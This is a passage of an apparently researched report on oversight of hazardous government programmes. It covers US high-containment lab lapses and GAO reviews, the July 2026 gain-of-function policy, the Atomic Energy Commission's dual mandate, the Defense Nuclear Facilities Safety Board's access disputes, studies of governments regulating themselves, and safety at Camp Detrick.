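The argument is sound as long as a new laboratory adds work and does not make existing laboratories safer. OSTP could still be right if the new laboratories mostly took over work from older, more dangerous ones. If the risk is proportional to the number of people handling pathogens, it rose by about a quarter between 2004 and 2008, not threefold. Settling this would require national data on accidents, staff and laboratories, which is roughly what GAO wanted somebody to collect.

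Britain had a more unified system. Anyone opening a high-containment laboratory had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, and needed its consent for work with genetically modified human pathogens or a licence for animal pathogens. The Executive's staff usually became involved at the design stage. This oversight did not prevent foot-and-mouth virus from escaping through a leaking pipe at the Pirbright site in 2007. In the same year, a new CDC level 4 building in Atlanta lost power, but nothing escaped. Construction workers next door had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and no one at the CDC had noticed. Local building codes did not require anyone to monitor the cable, and the United States had no national standards for building or maintaining such laboratories.

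### The lapses of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent anthrax samples, which staff wrongly believed to be dead, to CDC laboratories with weaker containment. In July it disclosed that its influenza laboratory had sent another federal laboratory a mild bird flu virus contaminated with the deadly H5N1 strain. The CDC halted shipments of high-hazard material on 11 July, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That month, NIH staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room on the NIH campus.

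The longest-running failure came to light in May 2015, when the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax by mistake. GAO reports that the shipments went to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide over 12 years. Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018) describes a similar error by a private laboratory, which repeatedly sent a potentially lethal form of ricin to a Homeland Security training centre from 2011 until the department noticed in late 2016.

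The shortage of inspectors does not explain the Dugway case well. On a three-year cycle, a registered laboratory would have had about four renewal inspections while the shipments continued. The shipments went out because staff wrongly believed they had killed the spores, and an inspector who checked the plans and records could easily have believed the same. The programme also lacked figures that might have revealed a pattern. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a review of such failures to inactivate pathogens, found that nobody knew how many had occurred between 2003 and 2015.

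The CDC and the Defense Department ran these laboratories themselves, so their managers should have been the first to find the problem. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, another 2016 review with the same main title, examined eight departments and 15 of their agencies. Most had incomplete policies for managing dangerous pathogens, and three departments and five agencies had none. Senior officials at five departments did not routinely receive inspection results, and those at four did not routinely receive incident reports, usually because no rule required anyone to send them. Extra inspectors would have produced more reports without ensuring that these officials received them.

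The following year, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticised the select agent programme for letting some agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create conflicts of interest. The CDC, for example, runs high-containment laboratories, funds work in state ones and houses the division that regulates human pathogens. GAO, which had long treated independence as a key element of effective oversight, made 11 recommendations. Staff counts do not measure this weakness, because even a well-paid and well-trained inspector may find it awkward to close a laboratory that reports to the same leadership.

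### How much harm, and what improved

None of the lapses in 2014 and 2015 led to a known outbreak among the public. GAO described laboratory accidents as rare and acknowledged that most had no serious consequences for workers, the public or the environment. Modern air filters and better building design had also reduced the danger. Defenders of the expansion can reasonably add that the country gained laboratories able to diagnose and study new diseases. In 1998 only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a level 3 public health laboratory, and by 2009 all 50 states did.

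This record without accidents is evidence against the view that thin oversight was producing disasters, but it is weaker evidence that the risk was acceptable. Even 25 years without an outbreak from a laboratory would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 11 per cent for the whole country (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Near misses would be more informative because there are more of them, but they are the incidents most likely to go unreported. Other countries have had worse luck. In 2004, a virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory and infected people outside it.

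Growth may have slowed, too. The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* put the number of laboratories under the select agent programme in 2017 at 276. That figure probably counts organisations rather than rooms, which would make it almost the same as the 2008 figure of 279 organisations with level 3 laboratories registered with the two overseers.

Rules and reporting tightened, but slowly. New select agent regulations in October 2012 required stronger security and checks on personnel. By November 2015, the CDC reported carrying out 91 recommendations from reviews of its lapses. The Defense Department set up a joint inspection team in 2016 and, in 2020, a system for spotting trends in inspection results. In September 2020, the Agriculture Department began requiring its laboratories to report incidents to senior officials within two business days, more than four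 years after GAO recommended such reporting.

One gap remained at the Defense Department. Its laboratories without select agents must be inspected at least twice a year, but the results go to the laboratory's own commander or director. GAO recommended that senior department officials see them as well, and closed the recommendation as not implemented after the department said in 2021 that it planned no further action.

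The 2009 recommendations fared worse. GAO lists seven, counting separately those addressed to two departments, and records three as implemented. The four it records as not implemented include the recommendation for a single national body. The label "implemented" also overstates what was achieved. GAO had asked for a way to share lessons from accidents, and it accepted an anonymous hotline for reporting safety problems. A hotline may well reveal problems, but it doesn't show other laboratories how to avoid them.

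### Gain-of-function research and the policy of July 2026

By 2025 the political argument had shifted from laboratories to gain-of-function research. These experiments alter a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts, often to learn how a virus might evolve. Successive federal policies between 2012 and 2024 had required extra review of the riskiest experiments. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments and called for a new policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 120 days to produce it, according to *Trump Executive Order Halts Funding for High Risk Pathogen Research* (2025).

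The new policy took more than fourteen months. While researchers waited, GAO reported in January 2026 that the health department could refuse to fund research whose risks it could not reduce enough, but did not consistently publish the results of its reviews or the number of risky projects. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell how often the department had refused funding. Malone News' *GAO Report #2 on High Risk GOF Research* (2026) reproduces GAO's summary.

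*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the work could also cause serious harm to society. Research that might produce such an outcome needs a separate review before it can receive funding. The policy replaces earlier lists of agents and experiments with a judgement about risk and leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

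A scientist applying for a grant must first state in writing whether the proposal could meet the definition, and the institution must certify the answer. The funding agency then checks it. If the work might qualify, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps to write a risk assessment, which goes to a new independent, government-wide review body. That body has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation to the funding agency. Scientists who find that a funded project has become dangerous must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Scientists who make a false statement, and their institutions, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

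This is much more power to block experiments than most of the select agent system had, but the review body's independence is uncertain. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and its recommendations only inform the agencies' decisions. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report publicly each year. It may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists stated that their work was not dangerous, but it does not have to audit any. The policy gives it no budget or minimum staff. Because it must review every doubtful proposal in the country, it could fall behind as the CDC's inspectors did. Research would be on hold in the meantime, so the agencies would be under pressure to hurry the reviews.

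The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the body and 17 November for issuing guidance to institutions. In late July, NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements.

Reactions divide partly over whether better containment could make this research safe enough. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training rather than risk banning work that helps to detect and treat disease. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and thinks case-by-case review is necessary because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment.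 Both points can be true. A ban needs fewer inspectors than a large permitted programme, but someone still has to decide whether each project is banned, and a broad definition makes that job bigger.

The NIH has also proposed to close part of the gap that GAO described in 2009. Its draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would extend its safety rules beyond genetically altered material to natural pathogens, toxins and other biological hazards at the institutions it supports. Each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which the agency would approve for four years at a time (NIH, 2026). Any incident in a level 3 or 4 laboratory would have to be reported. The agency asked for comments by 19 October.

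Neither policy would cover laboratories with no federal money, though they are encouraged to follow the July rules voluntarily. The White House acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. The July policy counts money for building or renovating level 3 and 4 laboratories as research, but it requires reviewers to ask only whether the work is dangerous or involves a risky foreign partner. Neither policy makes anyone responsible for deciding whether the country needs another laboratory or for adding up the risk from those it already has.

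## Agencies that both promote and regulate: American nuclear research

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work from 1947 until January 1975. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it responsible for nuclear weapons, for encouraging private companies to build power reactors, and for protecting the public from those reactors. It therefore had a dual mandate, a duty both to promote an activity and to regulate it. The CDC, by contrast, oversees some of its own laboratories, but Congress never asked it to build up a laboratory industry. Some agencies still have a dual mandate, such as the US Commerce Department, which promotes American business and also tests AI models.

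### What a dual mandate does to decisions

An agency that looks only at its own accounts may skip a safety test that is well worth doing for the public. Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault would delay the programme at a cost of $200 million, while leaving it would carry a 5 per cent chance of an accident that costs the public $20 billion. The test and any repair would cost $50 million on average and avoid an expected $200 million of harm. But if only $500 million of the accident's cost fell on the agency, its expected saving would be $5 million, less than the cost of the test alone.

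Career incentives can also favour building reactors over regulating them. If Congress and the White House judge an agency by the reactors it gets built, the people who get them built will tend to rise, and safety specialists will depend on those people for funding and promotion. The agency also controls the release of bad news about its own programme. It can play down a worrying result without lying, because an experiment nearly always differs from the real reactor in some way, and a manager can honestly call the result preliminary.

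There is a reasonable case for combining the roles. In the 1950s almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have struggled to find staff. A regulator with no programme of its own also loses nothing when work is delayed, and may demand tests whose expense and delay outweigh the harm they prevent. An agency that weighed promotion and safety fairly would do better than a pure promoter or a pure regulator, but a combined agency's budget and reputation usually depend much more on one role than the other.

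### The AEC as promoter and regulator

An early dispute concerned Fermi 1, a breeder reactor (one that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes) that a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build near Detroit. In June 1956 the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC declined to publish the advice and issued a construction permit in August. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and making its reports on licence applications public. The AEC argued that the group would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it, and the Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961.

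The AEC remained reluctant to publish bad news. In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven National Laboratory updated a 1957 estimate of the damage a reactor accident could do. Reactors had become much larger, which made the worst case more severe. The AEC told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseer in Congress, that the consequences might exceed the earlier figures, but it did not release the study until 1973, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The committee was about as committed to nuclear power as the agency was, so Congress provided little independent pressure.

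In 1961 the AEC removed its regulatory staff from the control of the general manager, who ran its promotional work. A director of regulation now reported directly to the five commissioners, but they still oversaw both promotion and regulation, and the agency spent most of its money on weapons, nuclear materials and reactor development.

Then utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers. Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), an official history, reports that the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. Staff per case therefore fell to about 21 per cent of the starting level, a steeper fall than in the CDC's inspectors per laboratory after 2004. Without working more efficiently, the larger staff could have kept up the old standard only if about 92 per cent of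 the original work did not grow with the caseload. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, so some of the shortage led to delay rather than less scrutiny.

### Breeders, water reactors and the core cooling dispute

The regulators had almost no research programme of their own. The division that developed reactors also controlled most of the work on reactor safety. Milton Shaw, a veteran of the naval reactors programme, ran the division from the mid-1960s. His priority was the breeder reactor, which the AEC saw as the long-term future of nuclear power. In June 1971 President Nixon promised to demonstrate a breeder by 1980. Shaw regarded ordinary water-cooled reactors as a mature technology whose remaining problems were largely for manufacturers to solve. But utilities were building water-cooled reactors, and regulators who wanted experiments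 on them had to compete with the breeder for the division's money and attention.

The main safety question was what happens when a large pipe breaks. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down because its fission products continue to decay. If the cooling water escapes, the fuel's metal cladding starts to overheat within seconds, and an emergency core cooling system has to pump in new water before the fuel melts. By the mid-1960s, reactors had grown so large that a molten core might break through the containment building, so safety depended heavily on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

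In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a pipe break in a model reactor with an electrically heated core. Very little of the emergency water reached the core, because steam pushed it out through the break. The model was far smaller than a power reactor and had a different design, so the AEC could reasonably say that emergency cooling in a real reactor might still work, but it had no large test to show that it would. The AEC had been planning a suitable facility, the Loss-of-Fluid Test in Idaho, since the early 1960s, but the project was years behind schedule, partly because Shaw's division kept changing its design and quality requirements.

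The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 that required a company to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a pipe break. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the rules in one licensing case after another, and the AEC moved the argument into a single national hearing. The hearing opened in January 1972, took up 125 days over about a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

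The critics got their best evidence from the AEC's own specialists. Under cross-examination, engineers from the Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories said they doubted the calculations or the data behind them. Robert Gillette reported in *Science* in September 1972 that some laboratory staff thought Shaw's division had discouraged open discussion of safety problems. Most of these doubts were already known inside the laboratories, and outsiders heard them because the hearing let opponents question the staff directly.

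The final rule, in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F, restricted how much of the cladding could oxidise, and required cautious assumptions in the calculations. Opponents thought it far too weak. The AEC's organisation changed more than its rules did. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned.

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, lost his post at the end of the same year. He wrote in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. This is Weinberg's own account, and he had also quarrelled with Washington over his preference for a different type of reactor. Even so, other laboratory directors would almost certainly have concluded that raising safety concerns could endanger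 their jobs.

The AEC was probably right that the reactor hardware was safe. When the Idaho facility finally ran a loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. By then about 70 power reactors were operating in the United States. The agency had licensed them without this evidence because it gave priority to a breeder demonstration plant, which Congress cancelled in 1983.

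### What the split of 1974 changed

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and weapons work and research to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. According to Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), three House Democrats who wrote to the Energy Secretary that year said the act was meant to end the conflict between regulating and promoting the industry, partly to increase public confidence. The act also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask a reactor developer for experiments.

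The NRC inherited the AEC's regulators and their habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Splitting the AEC had removed a bad incentive but had not changed how the regulators saw their job.

It also covered only commercial nuclear power. The weapons sites and the government's own research reactors mostly stayed with the agency that ran them. The Energy Secretary is still both "operator and regulator" of the weapons facilities, a phrase from the law quoted in Sosson's slides for the department, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) says that shielding the sites from independent oversight to maximise weapons production seriously harmed workers, nearby communities and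 the environment. Congress acted only after a series of revelations about unsafe operations in the 1980s and pressure from workers and residents.

### A safety board that can only advise

In September 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review safety at the weapons sites and advise the Secretary of Energy, rather than put the sites under the NRC. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board is the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight there.

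The board ordinarily cannot order work to stop. It issues formal recommendations, which Exchange Monitor explains the department can reject as long as it responds publicly. The board can also demand reports by a set date and tell Congress when the department withholds information. Its strongest legal right is to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse access only to individuals who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties.

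A dispute over the Savannah River site in South Carolina, which processes tritium for weapons, shows the extent of this power. In 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers near the tritium buildings, who could receive large radiation doses after a serious accident such as a fire caused by an earthquake. The department rejected the recommendation, and the board then required an annual report on safety upgrades at the site. The board did not receive the report due in April 2026.

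The board is small for the job. The law caps its staff at 130, and its budget was about $42 million in 2024. Defense Daily, reporting on a GAO audit of October 2026, puts the cost of modernising the weapons complex at roughly $200 billion over two decades. The board's budget is about 0.4 per cent of the yearly average of $10 billion. The comparison is rough, because some of the modernisation money goes on things outside the board's remit, and the board also covers cleanup sites that the $200 billion leaves out. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons work, has also been losing staff. Its federal workforce fell from 1,991 in early fiscal 2025 to 1,755 a little over a year later, while its workload reached the highest level since the Cold War.

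### One member and eight refusals

The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), it had not had all five since before the Covid-19 pandemic. It lost its quorum early in 2025, when its former chair Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left when his term ended in October, and Patricia Lee became the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). GAO notes that a law for fiscal 2020 stops members from staying past their terms in most cases, so the board cannot rely on members whose terms have expired.

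The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. That year ended in early 2026, and in November the Arms Control Association was still complaining that the White House had not nominated enough members. The loss matters because the department, though free to reject a formal recommendation, must do so publicly.

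*U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes the staff's continuing work on the plutonium building at Los Alamos, the subject of a board report in October 2025. But the board's access got worse quickly. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). In its January 2026 letter, it again listed no formal denials but complained of slow responses (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). In July 2026 it reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

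Some of the refusals concern meetings and schedules, but others deny the board information or help it needs for safety reviews. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, the NNSA approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two facilities. It then refused to show the board the technical reviews behind the exemptions, saying they were for internal purposes. The NNSA also paused its help with a review of the electrical testers that Pantex workers use on nuclear explosives, and the board has been unable to do that review. The testers could cause serious hazards if they sent stray current into a weapon.

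The department has given several reasons for withholding information from the board. In a memorandum of 10 March 2026, two senior officials claimed that the Secretary can refuse access to matters outside the board's jurisdiction, which covers only defence nuclear facilities. Staff in Nevada have accordingly blacked out information about other facilities in the reports they send. Officials have also described some documents as part of decisions not yet made. Some career staff have argued that the department need not answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum.

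The concern about unfinished decisions has some force, since people may speak less freely with an outside inspector on the call. The jurisdiction argument is weaker because, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) points out in its April letter to the Energy Secretary, the law lets the board, not the department, judge what it needs to see. The department had taken a similar position in a 2018 internal order. In 2021, after that earlier trouble over access, Congress told the two agencies to agree on how they would work together, and the board says many of the new restrictions breach the agreement. If the department can decide which facts fall within the board's remit, it can avoid scrutiny without rejecting a recommendation.

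The dispute was still going on in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on it in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The board's missing members are a separate problem from the refusals. GAO also notes that earlier assessments blamed a decline in the board's effectiveness largely on bad relations among its own members, though the board had fixed most of the problems those assessments identified.

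### The rewritten reactor directives

The Department of Energy's right to regulate its own reactors mattered little to the public while it applied only to a handful of research reactors on government land. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pilot programme for new reactor designs, with the goal that three would sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Companies pay for the reactors, but the department approves them, including some outside its laboratories that would ordinarily need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The programme therefore moves part of the commercial industry back under an agency that promotes it.

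The department sets many of its safety requirements in internal "orders", which it can change without asking for public comment. Over the following months, officials rewrote more than a dozen of them and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. NPR obtained copies and reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They had replaced seven security directives, totalling over 500 pages, with a single 23-page directive.

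Some changes in wording matter more than the lower page count, which proves little because old rules accumulate repetition. Earlier rules prohibited discharges of radioactive material into sewers not owned by the federal government, with limited exceptions, but under the new orders such discharges "should be avoided". The orders also drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which made operators reduce exposure below the legal limit whenever they could. They no longer require an engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system, and they raise the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation starts.

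The department says it removed unnecessary burdens and that this will speed up innovation without reducing safety. It calls the role of responsible engineer an "unnecessary burden" because other procedures do the same job, and says none of the deleted security requirements was significant. On radiation, Kathryn Huff, who headed the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, agrees that the old principle deserves another look, since managers have often applied it more strictly than "reasonable" implies. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, accepts that lowering doses cost the industry money but does not think the principle has caused much trouble.

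The critics object as much to the process as to the contents. Huff told NPR she would have wanted public discussion of the weaker environmental rules. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump dismissed in 2025, doubts that the cuts will even save time, because detailed rules told contractors how to comply. Lyman argues in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) that vague standards leave too much to the companies. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department published the orders in February 2026, a month after the first story and after a freedom of information request. In January the department had told NPR that it expected to post them later in the year.

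In January 2026 the department proposed a change to its worker safety rules. Because these rules are formal regulations, the law required the department to publish the proposal and invite comments. Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) lists the advantages the department claimed for the change, including flexibility and lower costs. The department's other change, which served the same reactor programme, took effect before outsiders could contest it.

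In early 2026 about 30 experts from the department and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs from ten companies, or roughly four experts per design. Each company also had a "concierge team", reporting directly to the Secretary, to move its application along. The department says these teams have no authority over the reviewers. Even if that is true, a reviewer who holds up a design knows that the Secretary's representatives want it approved.

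A separate regulator can still face this pressure. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that over 400 people have left the NRC since Trump took office, with heavy losses in the reactor safety teams. According to records it reviewed, Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Energy Department, told a meeting to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC itself proposed removing the "as low as reasonably achievable" language from its rules while keeping the dose limits. However, the NRC published its proposal as a draft rule, so legal separation still gave the public a chance to object, which the department's orders had not done.

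### Do governments regulate themselves badly?

The nuclear record consists of a few memorable cases, most of which became known because something went wrong. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued more generally, in a 1977 essay called *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, that a regulator has much less power over another public body than over a company. An agency has allies in Congress and elsewhere, and can often win an exemption through a lawsuit or a new law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost repeatedly in court over the Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the environmental laws blocking it. Wilson and Rachal concluded that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

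Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, turned this into a testable theory. An operator obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty it expects for breaking it. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment to its customers, whereas a public agency has to persuade politicians to pay. Breaking the rule also costs a company more, because it may lose customers and investors as well as paying a fine. A regulator that fines an agency takes money from the public it is supposed to protect. It can seldom close the agency, and the agency is more likely than a company to win an appeal. Konisky and Teodoro therefore expected public bodies to break more rules and receive fewer severe penalties.

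They tested this on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public and private facilities of these types do similar work under the same rules. The estimates account for factors such as facility size, past record, state, and local income and poverty.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
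|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules | 9% more likely (1 percentage point) | Yes |
| High-priority violator of air rules | 20% more likely (1 percentage point) | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more (0.02 a year) | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more (0.18 a year) | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for air violators | About 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty for air violators | About 20% less likely | Yes |
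| Formal action against water violators | About 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. An extra 0.02 health violations a year is one more violation every 50 years at a typical public utility. The gap is bigger for monitoring violations, such as missed water samples or late reports, at about one more every five or six years. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations reflect management better, since a utility cannot control how clean its river is.

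When the researchers widened the air pollution analysis to every facility that has to report to the federal government, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to the variety of facilities in the larger group. They also argue that their statistically insignificant results on penalties still matter, because the data cover nearly all the facilities concerned. That is a fair argument for the results as a description of what happened in those years, but a weaker one for the theory, since chance could still have produced differences of that size.

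Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) complicates the idea that public or private ownership is what counts. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of American power reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that had not changed hands, using measures such as fires, radiation doses to workers and serious enforcement actions. She found that safety improved after the sales, although some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners, and that the reactors also generated more electricity. A likely reason is that a fault serious enough to threaten safety often shuts the reactor down, which costs an owner more when it sells electricity at market prices.

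Most of the sellers were already private companies whose prices state regulators controlled, so Hausman mainly shows what a change in incentives can do when reactors pass from one private owner to another. The NRC oversaw the reactors throughout, so her result does not support letting operators regulate themselves.

Neither study looked at research programmes or at a true dual mandate. Konisky and Teodoro examined operators that answered to an outside regulator, either the Environmental Protection Agency or a state. Only about 3 per cent of the public facilities in their data were federal, while nearly all the American nuclear programmes discussed here were. The studies also do not explain why Naval Reactors, which both builds and regulates the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, has a strong safety record. Both studies count failures that were already defined, such as a missed water sample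 or a fire. In 1970, the hardest question about emergency cooling was whether the system would work at all, and an operator could have followed every existing rule without finding out.

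## Secrecy and safety in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes

In 1972, a public hearing that the AEC was required to hold revealed that the agency's own engineers doubted its cooling calculations. Secret programmes hold no such hearings. The United States developed biological weapons until 1969, mainly at Camp Detrick in Maryland (renamed Fort Detrick in 1956), and the Soviet Union ran a larger programme that it concealed until the early 1990s. Hundreds of workers in the American programme became infected, but the programme also produced many of the safety practices that laboratories still use. In 1979, a leak from a Soviet facility killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat.

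### Why secrecy disables complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways legislatures can supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by inspecting a sample of the agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to complain, and investigate when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and point them to problems that voters care about.

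Fire-alarm oversight works only if the people harmed know they were harmed and have some idea who was responsible. Under secrecy they usually know neither, and employees who do know can go to prison for telling them. That leaves inspection by people with security clearance, who are few and often work for the sponsor. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a school of thought that equates delegation with abdication, because officials can use their expertise to mislead the legislature. This view comes close to describing a secret weapons programme, though it seems too pessimistic for most agencies.

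### Worker safety at Camp Detrick

The American programme had 3,900 staff at four sites at its wartime peak, according to an internal history that the Army wrote in 1977 and released, with deletions, more than thirty years later (U.S. Army, 2009). Detrick had a safety programme from May 1943, but at first staff did much of the work on open benches. In *Pandora's Gamble*, Young (2023) reports an Army doctor's estimate that 13 to 48 per cent of laboratory workers became infected, depending on the organism.

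When the Army first told the public about the programme in January 1946, it reported 60 proven infections that had needed treatment. It said that 52 of the patients had recovered completely and the other eight were recovering well. Detrick's safety records, which Young examined, show 70 infected workers in 1944 and 1945 alone. Of 17 workers who caught brucellosis, a disease that can cause months of recurring fever, at least nine became permanently disabled or needed a medical discharge. The two totals may differ because of what counted as needing treatment, but the disabilities are much harder to reconcile with the Army's announcement, which outsiders could not check.

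Arnold Wedum, a physician with a PhD in bacteriology, arrived in 1946 and ran the safety division. Most infections followed no obvious accident, so his staff investigated each case and looked for hidden hazards in routine laboratory tasks. When a worker fell ill after opening a box that contained a broken tube, they repeated the accident with a harmless virus to measure the danger. Their most important remedy was the ventilated safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker. The most protective type is fully enclosed, with built-in gloves.

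*Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* (Wedum, 1953), which the Army kept secret until 1979, reports that the number of staff in hospital with laboratory infections rose from 14 in 1949 to 28 in 1951 as the work expanded. It fell to 22 in 1952, after cabinets became common. Wedum credits the cabinets, but a fall this small could easily be chance.

His comparison of buildings is better evidence. During the war, between 27 and 44 per cent of the people in the main brucellosis laboratory caught the disease. Once building T-430 had its safety equipment, its staff worked on brucellosis for 16 months without a case. Vaccination can't explain this, because no good vaccine existed. Infections continued "with monotonous regularity" in three buildings that had little or no safety equipment.

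Wedum had the authority to stop work, although he worked for the operator. He refused new hazardous work unless it was adequately safe from the start, which blocked parts of three planned programmes. He was more lenient with existing work. The engineering division had too few staff to install cabinets quickly, and most outside contractors could not install them because of the vaccinations and the risk of illness. Wedum therefore had to choose between halting research and letting more people fall ill, and he let some research continue if a remedy was expected. His own division was also short of staff. He planned to drop its formal bacteriology courses unless he got more people, and he admitted that routine safety control was deficient.

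Some supervisors resisted him passively. In 1964 he told a group of safety experts that medical staff were more reluctant than engineers or chemists to let anyone examine their whole research process.

Infection totals for the whole programme vary by source. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010) lists 128 infections in the 1940s, 205 in the 1950s and 42 in the 1960s, a total of 375. It omits at least 14 cases of psittacosis and valley fever that Wedum recorded. *Germs*, a book on biological weapons, puts the total at 456, with three deaths, two from anthrax and one from Bolivian haemorrhagic fever. These gaps in the count are too small to explain the drop in the 1960s. Vaccines introduced between 1959 and 1965 probably contributed to it, in addition to the cabinets.

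The safety methods spread more freely than the rest of the work. Wedum's staff meetings led to a 1955 conference with the Army's other two biological weapons sites, and ABSA's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* traces the civilian biosafety profession to that conference.

### Exposing people who did not know

Secrecy did less harm to Detrick's workers than it might have, because sick workers could go to the base hospital, where doctors knew which diseases to look for and reported cases to the safety division. People outside the programme had no such protection. Wedum wrote that safety work should also protect "the surrounding community", but by 1953 two workers' wives had caught laboratory infections, one of them even though her husband had not been ill. The National Research Council nevertheless wrote in 2010 that no community infections had been reported, perhaps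 because it did not count workers' relatives.

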